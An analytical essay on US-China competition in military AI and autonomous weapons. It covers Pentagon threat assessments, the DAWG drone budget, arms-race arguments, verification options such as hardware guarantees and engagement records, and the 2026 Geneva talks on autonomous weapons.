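The main judgements barely changed from the year before. According to Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*, the 2025 edition also described China as seeking to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030 and making "steady but uneven" progress on the forces it could use to take Taiwan. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, sees a "structural shift" in how Washington frames technological rivalry, though the emphasis has changed more than the estimate.

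The agencies admit in their pages on weapons of mass destruction that dual-use technology makes it harder to detect new weapons and follow their progress. They do not apply this point to drones.

The Department of Defense wrote in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2021) that China had tested unmanned air, ground and maritime systems "with limited AI capabilities". In the 2024 edition, it described the Chinese military's "aspirations" to use AI for tasks including automated target recognition, and suggested that restricted access to Western technology might slow the work. The most detailed account is in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), which the department published under its new name, the Department of War. Chinese companies had advertised several unmanned systems as using AI to navigate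 and coordinate, but the department found that people generally still had to program fixed targets in advance, fly the machines remotely or give them extensive inputs. It judged the AI features shown at the 2024 Zhuhai air show to be either "aspirational" or modest.

The assessment is restrained even though the department would have benefited from a frightening one, which makes it more believable. But it is old, because the 2025 edition mostly describes 2024.

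In the 2021 edition, officials went further. They thought the PLA "would likely quickly benefit" from any useful civilian breakthrough, because China deploys new technology quickly and on a large scale, and because of military-civil fusion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's 2021 China Military Power Report* (2021) noted that the Pentagon gave little detail on how the PLA would use such breakthroughs. Four years later the Pentagon was still describing modest features, so any benefit to drones had apparently not come very quickly.

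The Pentagon's reports on China's military only partly separate research, purchases and fielded capability. One sentence in the 2025 edition groups these stages together, describing Chinese industry as "researching, developing, and delivering" AI to the PLA. Elsewhere, the report distinguishes a model of an aircraft from the aircraft itself, and calls the WZ-9, a drone that observers saw flying intermittently from a South China Sea base, "semi-operational". But it does not estimate how many autonomous weapons the PLA has. The 2021 edition gave launcher numbers for five classes of missile, but its table of aircraft had no line for drones.

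*What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026), an article in The National Interest from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington institute, complained that the intelligence agencies were underestimating America's adversaries. Its examples were cyber attacks and Taiwan. FDD (2025) also summarised the Pentagon's China report as showing the PLA's growing reliance on AI. The summary is accurate, but someone who read only that might imagine more capable drones than the Pentagon described.

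### Replies from Beijing and Moscow

Chinese officials usually respond to these reports by questioning the motive behind them. In December 2024 Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the Pentagon's report an attempt to amplify the "China threat" and justify American military supremacy, according to Asia Times. Liu Pengyu of the Chinese embassy said much the same about the 2025 threat assessment, according to StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S*. Neither man offered a different account of what Chinese drones can do.

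Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military expert, told the *Global Times* that Americans were judging China by their own standards. He was talking about aircraft carriers, but American analysts made the same mistake about Soviet bombers. Zhang also said that the Pentagon had listed the PLA's weaknesses, which undercuts the charge that it only exaggerates.

Chinese military leaders sound more ambitious than afraid when they write about AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, who saw AI as a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. A general who thinks this way would want autonomous weapons whether or not he could tell what the Americans had.

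Russian leaders have also treated a lead in AI as valuable. Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. But the US agencies describe Russia as worried about long-range precision weapons and missile defences, which Moscow thinks threaten its nuclear deterrent.

The agencies readily attribute a rival's arming to fear. They write that improvements to American satellites "will pose a security dilemma" and probably lead competitors to pursue new weapons. They also think some states keep chemical and biological weapons partly because they believe, as Soviet officials did, that the United States has them. They make no similar claim about autonomous weapons, but that may be only because they write so little about them.

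Fear of a rival can also encourage arms control talks. The agencies believe Chinese officials probably fear that Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence, would make the United States more willing to attack in a crisis. They think this is pushing China towards such talks, although they also expect China to keep improving its missiles.

### Alibaba, Baidu and BYD on the Pentagon's list

A law from 2021 requires the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. A company can qualify because the PLA owns or controls it, or because it contributes to China's defence industry through military-civil fusion. Under the second criterion, officials must decide which civilian firms to list when many have some military connection.

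In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list, which now has 188 firms, according to Asia Times. Alibaba runs online shops and data centres, and Baidu runs a search engine and driverless taxis. Listed firms lose access to US defence contracts and research funding. They can continue their ordinary business, but investors may take the listing as a warning of trade restrictions or removal from American stock exchanges.

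The published allegations have little to do with autonomous weapons. A declassified White House memo, which the *Financial Times* described in November 2025, accused Alibaba of giving the PLA customers' internet addresses and payment records. It also alleged that employees had passed on AI services and unpatched software flaws. A 2019 report by the research firm Radarlock described BYD's shared equipment and battery research with state arms makers, though batteries matter much more to cars than to drones.

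Alibaba called the memo's accusations a malicious public relations effort. Alibaba and the drug-services company WuXi AppTec both rejected the listing and said they operated independently of China's military. The Chinese embassy accused Washington of misusing national security to discriminate against foreign businesses. Asia Times reported that Baidu and BYD had not replied.

Alibaba's denial is hard to test against procurement records. PLA units have looked for servers that can run its Qwen models, but anyone can download Qwen. A unit could therefore use it without Alibaba's help, and the company could be telling the truth about its independence.

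The timing of the Pentagon's list of firms tied to the Chinese military suggests that it reflects diplomacy as well as military ties. The Pentagon published a version in February but quickly withdrew it because of diplomatic timing. It published the June version a few weeks after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing. Suspicion of Alibaba and Baidu predates both versions, since the Pentagon noted in 2021 that Beijing counted them among its 15 official "AI Champions". A firm's listing date therefore does not show when it began working for the PLA.

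China could apply the Pentagon's standard to American companies. Its list would then include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which the Pentagon gave contracts in July 2025 to bring advanced AI into national security work. Yet Anthropic refused to allow its models in autonomous weapons, and the US government declared it a supply chain risk. A list that sorts companies only into military and not military can't show that a company does national security work but refuses to allow its models in autonomous weapons.

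### From Replicator to a $54.6 billion request

When the Pentagon launched Replicator in August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. Officials planned to spend about $1 billion on it over two years. Because Hicks justified the program by citing forces that can be counted in satellite images, it is poor evidence that civilian research had concealed alarming progress in autonomous weapons.

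Replicator delivered far fewer drones than its planners promised, and in late 2025 the Pentagon replaced it with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). Trimble reports in *Debrief* that the new group started with about $225 million. The administration asked for $54.6 billion for fiscal year 2027.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) explains that most of that money depended on reconciliation, a separate bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority, rather than on the ordinary defence budget. PureSource News, a small site, reports that the group would have up to five years to commit this money. Spread evenly, it would come to about $11 billion a year.

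According to McDougal (2026), in *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans*, three of the four congressional defence committees had released their bills by August 2026, and none covered the $350 billion that the Pentagon wanted through reconciliation. Legislators were discussing a smaller package. Defense One (2026) lists DAWG first among the biggest losers if no reconciliation bill passes. According to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary*, the committee's bill provides $1 billion for DAWG and $1.4 billion for a task force that defends against small drones.

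Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, told reporters that the department requested the money through reconciliation because it gave more flexibility for urgent priorities and one-off surges, according to MeriTalk. Congress was less certain to approve the money by that route, which could suggest that officials did not greatly fear Chinese drones, but Hurst said, "We wouldn't ask for money if we didn't want it."

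Almost everything else in the request grew too. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration asked for $1.45 trillion for defence, 44 percent more than Congress had provided for 2026. DAWG accounts for about an eighth of the increase and under 4 percent of the total, so a reason that applies only to autonomous weapons would not explain most of the rise.

China publishes nothing comparable. Its announced defence budget for 2024 was about $231 billion, and the Pentagon put the true total at $304–377 billion. The $73 billion gap between the Pentagon's low and high figures is larger than the DAWG request. China does not announce what it spends on buying weapons or on military research, so even an exact total would not reveal the share spent on autonomy. CSET's estimate of $1.6 billion a year for all military AI is from 2021.

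Public figures aren't good enough to establish whether the United States or China spends more on autonomous weapons. The American figure of $54.6 billion is a request that Congress may mostly refuse, and it covers drones as well as software. The Chinese figure of $1.6 billion is an old estimate for AI alone, so comparing the two would misleadingly suggest a huge American lead.

### Other reasons to buy autonomous weapons

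The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have given armies reasons to want cheap drones. The US agencies concluded that combatants cannot keep replacing expensive weapons in a long war, and that some have made up for crude weapons by using large numbers of them. The Pentagon believes the PLA has tried to learn quickly from the use of autonomous platforms in Ukraine. If the United States and China are both copying what works in these wars, their purchases may rise together without either responding to the other.

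The timing of the spending fits the war in Ukraine better than the war with Iran. Replicator began 18 months after Russia's full-scale invasion. The American war with Iran started at the end of February 2026, and the Pentagon sent Congress its detailed budget on 21 April. A budget of that size takes many months to prepare, so the Iran war probably explains little of the original request, though it has since used up munitions that the Pentagon must replace.

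A shortage of people is a plausible motive, but the evidence for it is thinner. The PLA has to compete with better-paid civilian employers for science and engineering graduates. The Pentagon's account of "algorithmic warfare", fighting with the help of AI, includes putting fewer soldiers in danger. But Ukraine is still recruiting drone pilots, which suggests that drones have not saved much labour so far.

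Jamming is a stronger explanation. The Pentagon reported in 2024 that PLA electronic warfare units routinely practise jamming communications, radar and GPS. An American drone that lost its pilot's signal near Taiwan would be of little use unless it could operate on its own, so the United States would have reason to buy autonomy even if it knew that China had none. Buying it is still a response to China, but to a jamming capability that Americans have identified in Chinese exercises.

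Xin Qiang, an American studies scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Asia Times that US politicians and the military-industrial complex invent enemies to raise military spending and profit from it. *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, does name growth of the defence industry as a central theme, and the House committee set aside $836 million for cheap munitions from new suppliers. But the Pentagon also proposed reducing or ending funds for Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters and a radar aircraft, all programmes run by large, well-connected contractors (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Drone makers may have lobbied better, but these figures don't show that they did.

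Both governments also want to lead in AI for its own sake. The US agencies write that leadership gives the country a "first-mover advantage", and Chinese strategists hope to overtake the United States. These statements fit the prisoner's dilemma better than the stag hunt.

### The dispute over the term "arms race"

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, rejected the term "AI arms race" and called fears of one overblown. They compared AI to the internal combustion engine, a technology with many uses. Military spending on AI was still modest, and to them it looked like the routine adoption of a new technology, similar to the way armed forces had taken up computers over several decades.

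The argument that spending is modest is much weaker, at least for the United States, now that the Pentagon has requested $54.6 billion for one group. Horowitz and Scharre could reply that this is a small share of the total request and that Congress may not provide it. The claim that adoption is routine is harder to reconcile with Hicks's speech, because she named an opponent, which armies did not usually need to do to justify buying computers.

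Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) take the opposite view in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, writing that arms race dynamics are "already observable". They argue that smaller wars speed up military competition because armies test AI in them and the results spread. They point to an exchange of knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The US agencies, however, describe these countries' relationships as limited and mostly bilateral, and think that talk of "adversary alignment" overstates the cooperation.

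Even if Kempkey and colleagues are right about the race, their explanation does not support the argument about concealment. In their account, armies buy weapons because they have seen them work. Kempkey and colleagues also stress that their probabilities concern the direction of an effect, not its size, so a "likely" acceleration could be slight.

Hicks's speech is some evidence that the United States is arming in response to China, but in an arms race China would also be arming in response to the United States. The PLA measures itself against the United States, yet outsiders cannot match the dates of its drone purchases to American decisions. The public evidence therefore does not fully support the term "arms race", although "routine adoption" is now too weak a description.

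Although Horowitz and Scharre reject the term, they accept part of the argument about fear. They warn that governments may find military strength harder to judge as it comes to depend more on software, and may miscalculate. They add that it could become easier to judge if AI greatly improves intelligence gathering. They also quote Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who wondered how the United States should respond if competitors built "Terminators" that made decisions faster than people, even if those decisions were bad.

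Their main worry is a "race to the bottom" on safety. A government that expects its rival to deploy first may skip tests, and the rival may then do the same. They think similar pressure may have hastened the use of poison gas in the First World War. Such fear could reduce safety without increasing spending, so an observer would have to look at test schedules as well as budgets.

### Estimates and budgets in order

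A convincing case that fear caused the spending increase would have to show several events in order. First, the agencies would raise their estimate of China's progress in autonomous weapons because of ambiguous civilian evidence. Internal papers written before the budget decision would then cite that estimate. The new money would go to weapons meant to counter the feared capability, while unrelated programmes grew more slowly. Finally, spending would fall after later evidence showed that the estimate was too high.

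The public record looks different.

| Date | Public American estimate of Chinese autonomy | American programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Trials "with limited AI capabilities" | – |
| August 2023 | – | Replicator, about $1 billion over two years |
| December 2024 | "Aspirations", including automated target recognition | Replicator continues |
| Late 2025 | Features "aspirational" or modest | DAWG, about $225 million |
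| March–April 2026 | No mention in the threat assessment's China pages | $54.6 billion request for DAWG |

The estimate hardly changed, while the request for DAWG was about 240 times the group's first budget. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, that a growing overestimate of China pushes up spending.

A subtler version of the argument could still hold, in which lessons from Ukraine and fear of China together lead a state to arm. In the stag hunt from the formal models, a state with a suspicion of 27 percent held back because the threshold for arming was one in three. If the war in Ukraine convinced its officials that being caught unarmed would be twice as harmful as they had thought, the threshold would fall to one in five, and the state would arm even though its estimate of the rival had not changed.

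Correcting an overestimate of Chinese autonomy would help to separate the Pentagon's two possible motives for funding autonomous weapons, fear of hidden Chinese progress and concern about jamming. If a defector or a captured drone established that Chinese weapons still needed pilots, the fear should fade and a budget request based on it should shrink, while a request based on jamming would stay the same. Conversely, a cheap long-range radio link that nobody could jam would weaken the concern about jamming without affecting the fear of Chinese progress.

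Unlike the published request, budget drafts would show whether the figure for DAWG rose after a classified briefing on China, after a report from Ukraine, or only when the White House decided to ask for $1.45 trillion and departments needed ways to spend it.

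## Agreements and technical checks that could make capabilities visible

The United States and China are unlikely to show each other their budget drafts, but rival states have sometimes agreed to limit a weapon and let each other check compliance. This checking, called verification, relies on inspection, sensors or intelligence, and it would also show each side some of what the other has. Whether verification could work for autonomous weapons depends partly on how closely they resemble civilian machines.

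### Why some weapons are easier to limit than others

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, the political scientists who defined distinguishability and integration, examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. The study covers 29 cases because some technologies changed over time. They rated distinguishability as high or low by asking whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether engineers develop them differently, whether armed forces deploy theirs in a recognisable pattern, and how quickly a state could convert a civilian version to military use. They rated integration by how many tasks the technology performs and how cheaply a state can add more of it.

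Vaynman and Volpe argue that an agreement must reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing too many other secrets. Inspectors need to see more when military and civilian versions of a technology are hard to tell apart, and what they see is more likely to give away other secrets when the technology is widely used. In their example of a civilian drone factory, inspectors could confirm that it was not secretly making armed drones, but they would also learn how many drones it could build in a war, and their government could use this to choose targets.

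| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. States agreed limits with various kinds of checks. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States often agreed limits, but relied on their own intelligence or restricted the inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States agreed some limits, with a narrow scope or intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, space technology since 1970 and drones since 2006. States agreed almost nothing. |

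Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had severe verification problems, as Biopreparat showed. They rate early drones as easy to tell apart from civilian aircraft, so drones entered the dead zone only as cheap civilian models spread.

The pattern is less secure than it looks in the table. Three of the four groups are small, and Vaynman and Volpe did the rating themselves, presumably knowing how each negotiation had ended. Motor vehicles are one of the five cases in the dead zone, but few governments probably ever wanted to give up military lorries anyway.

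### Rockets, satellites and the verdict on AI

Rockets were once close to the dead zone, but moved away from it as missiles and space launchers became easier to tell apart. By 1962 American intelligence had found the main sites of the Soviet space programme, but it reported that the space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch facilities. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, the Americans asked to inspect both space and missile sites. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

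By 1971 American analysts could easily tell space launchers from missiles. Space launchers had grown to lift heavier loads, still burned liquid fuel and took off from well-known sites, while the military was putting its missiles in hardened silos. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and it agreed with the Soviet Union to limit long-range missiles in the 1970s.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that the change in the rockets mattered separately from improvements in satellites. The 1962 estimate supports this, because analysts could already find the sites but could not tell what the rockets were for. But a country can use silos to identify missiles only if it can photograph them, so better satellites must have helped. The Soviets had another reason to refuse in 1964, because a freeze would have locked in an American lead.

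Talks on anti-satellite weapons offer a cleaner comparison because they involved the same two governments. They failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused but could not prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might expose other military and civilian secrets. Poor relations do not explain the first failure well, since the superpowers signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979 while the satellite talks were stalling.

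The 24 technologies that Vaynman and Volpe rated did not include artificial intelligence, components such as microprocessors, or anything that only improves another weapon. They still extrapolate that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", because the signs of military use would be hidden in source code that states would not want to show. Their rating of drones is more direct evidence about autonomous weapons, although human pilots flew nearly all the drones in use by 2020, when the data end.

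### Measuring airframes and reading code

The least intrusive check is to limit something that outsiders can measure, such as a drone's size, range or payload. States have long done this with other weapons. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers without inspections, because intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction by its guns and armour.

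Physical measurements can distinguish weapons that look identical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a case from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, but software gives off no comparable signal.

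A limit on payload would restrict the damage a drone could do and expose few secrets, since armies already parade their larger drones. But it would not reveal whether a person or software chooses the target, and a state could comply by putting autonomous software in smaller airframes. A rule that every armed drone must carry a radio link would reveal more about this. Ukrainian experts identified the autonomous Molniya partly by its missing antenna. However, a drone can have an antenna and attack without using it, so inspectors would learn only that a person *could* control it. No arms agreement has included such a rule.

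Inspecting the code would reveal much more. Inspectors could check which categories of target the drone can recognise and whether it has to wait for a person's approval. They would then have to confirm that drones in the field ran the same version of the code. Ukrainian experts have read the memory of crashed drones, but no rivals have inspected each other's targeting software by agreement.

Even inspectors with full access to a drone's neural network could not reliably predict the drone's behavior by reading the very large number of learned values in it. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, write that methods for interpreting these networks are not yet mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept. A crew could easily cheat by loading different software after the inspectors left. The inspectors would also learn how to fool the drone, which is the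 secret its owner most needs to keep.

### Chips that report what they run

Some researchers hope to use AI chips to verify what code a system ran without revealing the code. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a second processor to an AI chip and enclosing it so that tampering disables the device. This "guarantee processor" could produce checkable statements about what the chip had done, or prevent it from breaking agreed rules. A drone's operator might, for instance, prove that the drone ran an approved program without revealing the program.

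The proposal uses some existing technology, including commercial security chips and open-source designs. But a government would be a more determined attacker than those commercial products face, and physical enclosures are harder to verify than software. Each side would also fear a hidden weakness in a design the other supplied. Some people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rivals design the system together and justify every choice. Failing that, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock if the two gave different results.

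Inspectors would then have to watch the factories, with cameras and resident staff, and test a random sample of finished chips. With a sample of one in a thousand, the chance of testing at least one chip from a batch of *n* compromised ones is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

Aarne and Petrie calculate that the chance is 63 percent for a batch of 1,000 chips. The same formula gives less than 10 percent for a batch of 100, which is enough chips for a useful drone swarm. To raise that chance to 95 percent, inspectors would have to test about 3 percent of all production, and some of the tests would disable the chips.

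The scheme is also a poor fit for small drones. Aarne and Petrie include military machines among its possible uses, but they aim it at the most powerful AI chips and accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably remain available. Those amounts would hardly matter for training the largest models, but they would be enough for many drones. An army that wanted to cheat could install the approved chip, leave it sending accurate reports, and connect the weapon to an ordinary chip beside it. Inspectors would have to open the airframe to detect the second chip, which would also show them the rest of the design.

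### Records of attacks and rules on use

An army could also keep a sealed record of each attack, including the camera footage, the software's target identification and whether a person approved the attack. Such a record from Libya in 2020 might have settled whether a Kargu-2 attacked by itself. In their 2024 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues ask for more openness, through detailed public reports on what autonomous weapons can do, where armies deploy them and with what results, and through independent observers in command centres.

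To deter an army from rewriting an engagement record later, the drone could transmit a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents. But it shows only that the record is unaltered, and software could be written to record an approval that nobody gave. Impact usually destroys an attack drone's memory, and jamming may prevent a drone from transmitting. Handing over the full record would show an enemy what the software can recognise and from how far away. Armed forces already keep video from many of their drones, but no arms agreement obliges rivals to share engagement records.

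Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when states cannot verify limits on a technology, they may do better to regulate behaviour. The 1925 Geneva Protocol did this for chemical and biological weapons by banning their use on the battlefield, where other states were most likely to notice it. For autonomous weapons, the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, the Geneva group of experts, says states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The ICRC (2026) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

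Some of these rules are fairly easy to monitor and would expose few secrets. A drone that attacks far outside a declared area has broken a rule on area, whatever software it carries. The rule on human judgement is much harder to monitor, because a state accused of breaking it can say that an operator chose the target. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge another drawback of rules on use: other states can respond only after the damage is done. In peacetime, a government would learn almost nothing from these rules about what its rival owned.

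### Building confidence without limits

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control. Private companies lead the work, much of it needs no large facilities, and the technology could change considerably during a long negotiation. In the meantime, they favour confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. They draw on a 2020 proposal by Michael Horowitz and colleagues for the leading AI countries to tell each other more about military research.

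Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that governments disclose the broad capabilities and deployments of their autonomous weapons and agree on levels of autonomy. Agreed levels would help because existing terms are unclear about how much control a person has. "Human in the loop" once suggested hands-on remote control, they write, but it increasingly covers a person who presses a button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why. If a government declared a drone to be under close human control as defined by the agreed levels, a recovered wreck with no antenna could disprove the claim.

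*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a voluntary international body to set testing standards, partly to catch failures such as a targeting model trained on images of forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Each government would test its weapons with its own staff, so it would not have to reveal sensitive details. This could make the weapons safer, but a rival would have only the government's word that they had passed. The paper also suggests the body could coordinate audits and verify compliance, which would require much more access than self-testing.

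A disclosure can be false or selective, and in some formal models even accurate information makes a race more dangerous. A modest exchange of facts still seems worth trying, because it would require little and either side could stop. It would mainly help by giving analysts specific statements to compare with procurement records and wreckage.

American and Chinese leaders have made the most progress on human control of nuclear weapons, where they probably disagreed least. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not cover drones, and neither government can inspect the other's nuclear command system to check compliance. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) support a binding ban on AI making decisions to use nuclear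 weapons, but find that existing proposals lack international commitment and technical detail.

### The Geneva talks at the end of 2026

The UN talks on autonomous weapons ended the year with a new mandate but no commitment to a treaty. The group of experts met formally for 30 days over three years before adopting its September report. Austria's delegate told a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced large changes at the last minute, including the deletion of important paragraphs, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said each state should choose its own form of human control. China welcomed the report and supported further rules but did not say whether they should be binding. Turkey had already said, according to another United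 Nations transcript, that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument.

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations on autonomous weapons in 2027 and a draft treaty that year. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that on 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Six days later, 163 countries voted for a resolution that Løvold takes as evidence of broad support for international controls. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. On the opening day of the November conference, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia, both major arms producers,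 looked set to object.

On 21 November the parties told the experts to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and put off deciding whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty.

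A binding treaty modelled on the December 2025 draft would still give rivals little information about each other's capabilities. The draft has no inspections, no declarations of weapons and no body to investigate complaints. States would review the legality of their own weapons and investigate their own incidents. The draft encourages them to share how they conduct legal reviews, but only voluntarily and with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. These omissions are understandable, since the talks grew out of concern for civilians and human control. But they make the number of states in favour of a treaty a poor guide to how many would let a rival inspect their drones.

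### Whether to restrict civilian research

A government that cannot see its rival's weapons may try to stop the rival from learning from domestic laboratories by classifying papers, controlling software exports or restricting researchers' travel. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) call restrictions on AI hardware and software "futile" because they consider the global spread of autonomous weapons inevitable. They still expect countries that lead in expertise, data and chips to try restrictions, and they fear this would lead to censorship of civilian research, monitoring of scientists and less collaboration across borders.

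The 2025 paper adds that uncertainty makes such measures more likely, because officials who do not know how much civilian AI matters to security may regulate too much to guard against the worst case. It also argues that policymakers, to avoid investing too little, may overestimate what autonomous weapons can do. This is close to the argument about fear, but the paper does not measure how often it happens. Most of its authors are academic researchers, who would bear much of the burden of restrictions, though one works at the US Army War College.

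Restriction could improve security even if it only slows the spread of the technology. A delay of a year or two could matter in a crisis, and a rival that has to repeat the work spends money and makes mistakes. Chinese defence researchers have already used American models, and the Pentagon has suggested that restricted access to Western technology might slow China down. This reasoning is persuasive for things that few people have, such as an unreleased model or a library of labelled military images, but weak for a vehicle detector that anyone can already download.

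The two sides disagree less about military data than the word "futile" suggests. Simmons-Edler and colleagues support regulating explicit weapons research and military datasets, but not basic research or general civilian models. Armies already keep much of their data secret, so formal restrictions would not make rivals' estimates of their progress much worse.

Classifying general AI research would do more damage to those estimates. Publications are among the best evidence of what a country could build in a few years, and without them a rival would have to rely more on guesswork. The silence might also alarm the rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. He was right, but he could not tell from the missing papers how far the work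 had gone. If American research on machine vision disappeared from journals, Chinese analysts might conclude that it was being used for weapons, even if officials had only been cautious.

Separating military from civilian research would be less harmful than hiding both. The 2025 paper recommends that universities and companies disclose their military funding and keep military staff, models and computers apart from civilian ones. This is meant to protect academic freedom, but it could also make civilian work easier to recognise, much as silos once made missiles easier to tell from space rockets. Outsiders would need a way to check the declarations, since East China Normal University won a military contract despite its low-risk rating.

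The Chinese and American governments are moving in the opposite direction. China has a policy of military-civil fusion, and a Pentagon innovation office has proposed putting military AI centres inside American universities. According to the 2025 paper, many institutions that once published rules on military work have quietly moved away from them.
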